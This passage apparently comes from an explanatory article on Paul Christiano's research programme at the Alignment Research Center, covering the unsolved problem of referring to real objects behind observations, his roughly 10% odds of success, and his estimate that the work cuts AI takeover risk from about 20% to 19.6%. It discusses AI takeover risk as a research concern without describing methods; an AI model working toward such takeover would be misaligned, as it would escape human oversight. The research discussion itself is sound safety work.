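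Christiano says part of the problem is unsolved. The Center currently works on computations with a precise meaning, and next plans to consider observable events, which he thinks are still fairly easy to define. The hardest step is referring to something behind the observations, such as the actual diamond rather than its image. He would like to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain patterns in what people observe, but says this is far from a complete account. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says the Center has not spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck.

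### Christiano's odds

When Christiano announced his return in August 2026, he gave the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The Center would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods would have to work for models trained on real-world data, and keep learning about the world separate from analysing the model. Researchers would also have to be able to use the resulting estimates to answer questions they couldn't answer by sampling.

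He estimates that the Center's work over the next few years, including some smaller benefits, will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of eliminating a 20% risk would reduce it to 18%. His estimated reduction is smaller, presumably because success would leave some risk and because someone might reach the same goals later without the Center's current work.

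The programme's head made these personal judgements in a post that also advertised jobs at the Center, and he gives no detailed calculation. He describes the programme as a specific and falsifiable technical bet. If it is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months of the post, between February and August 2027.
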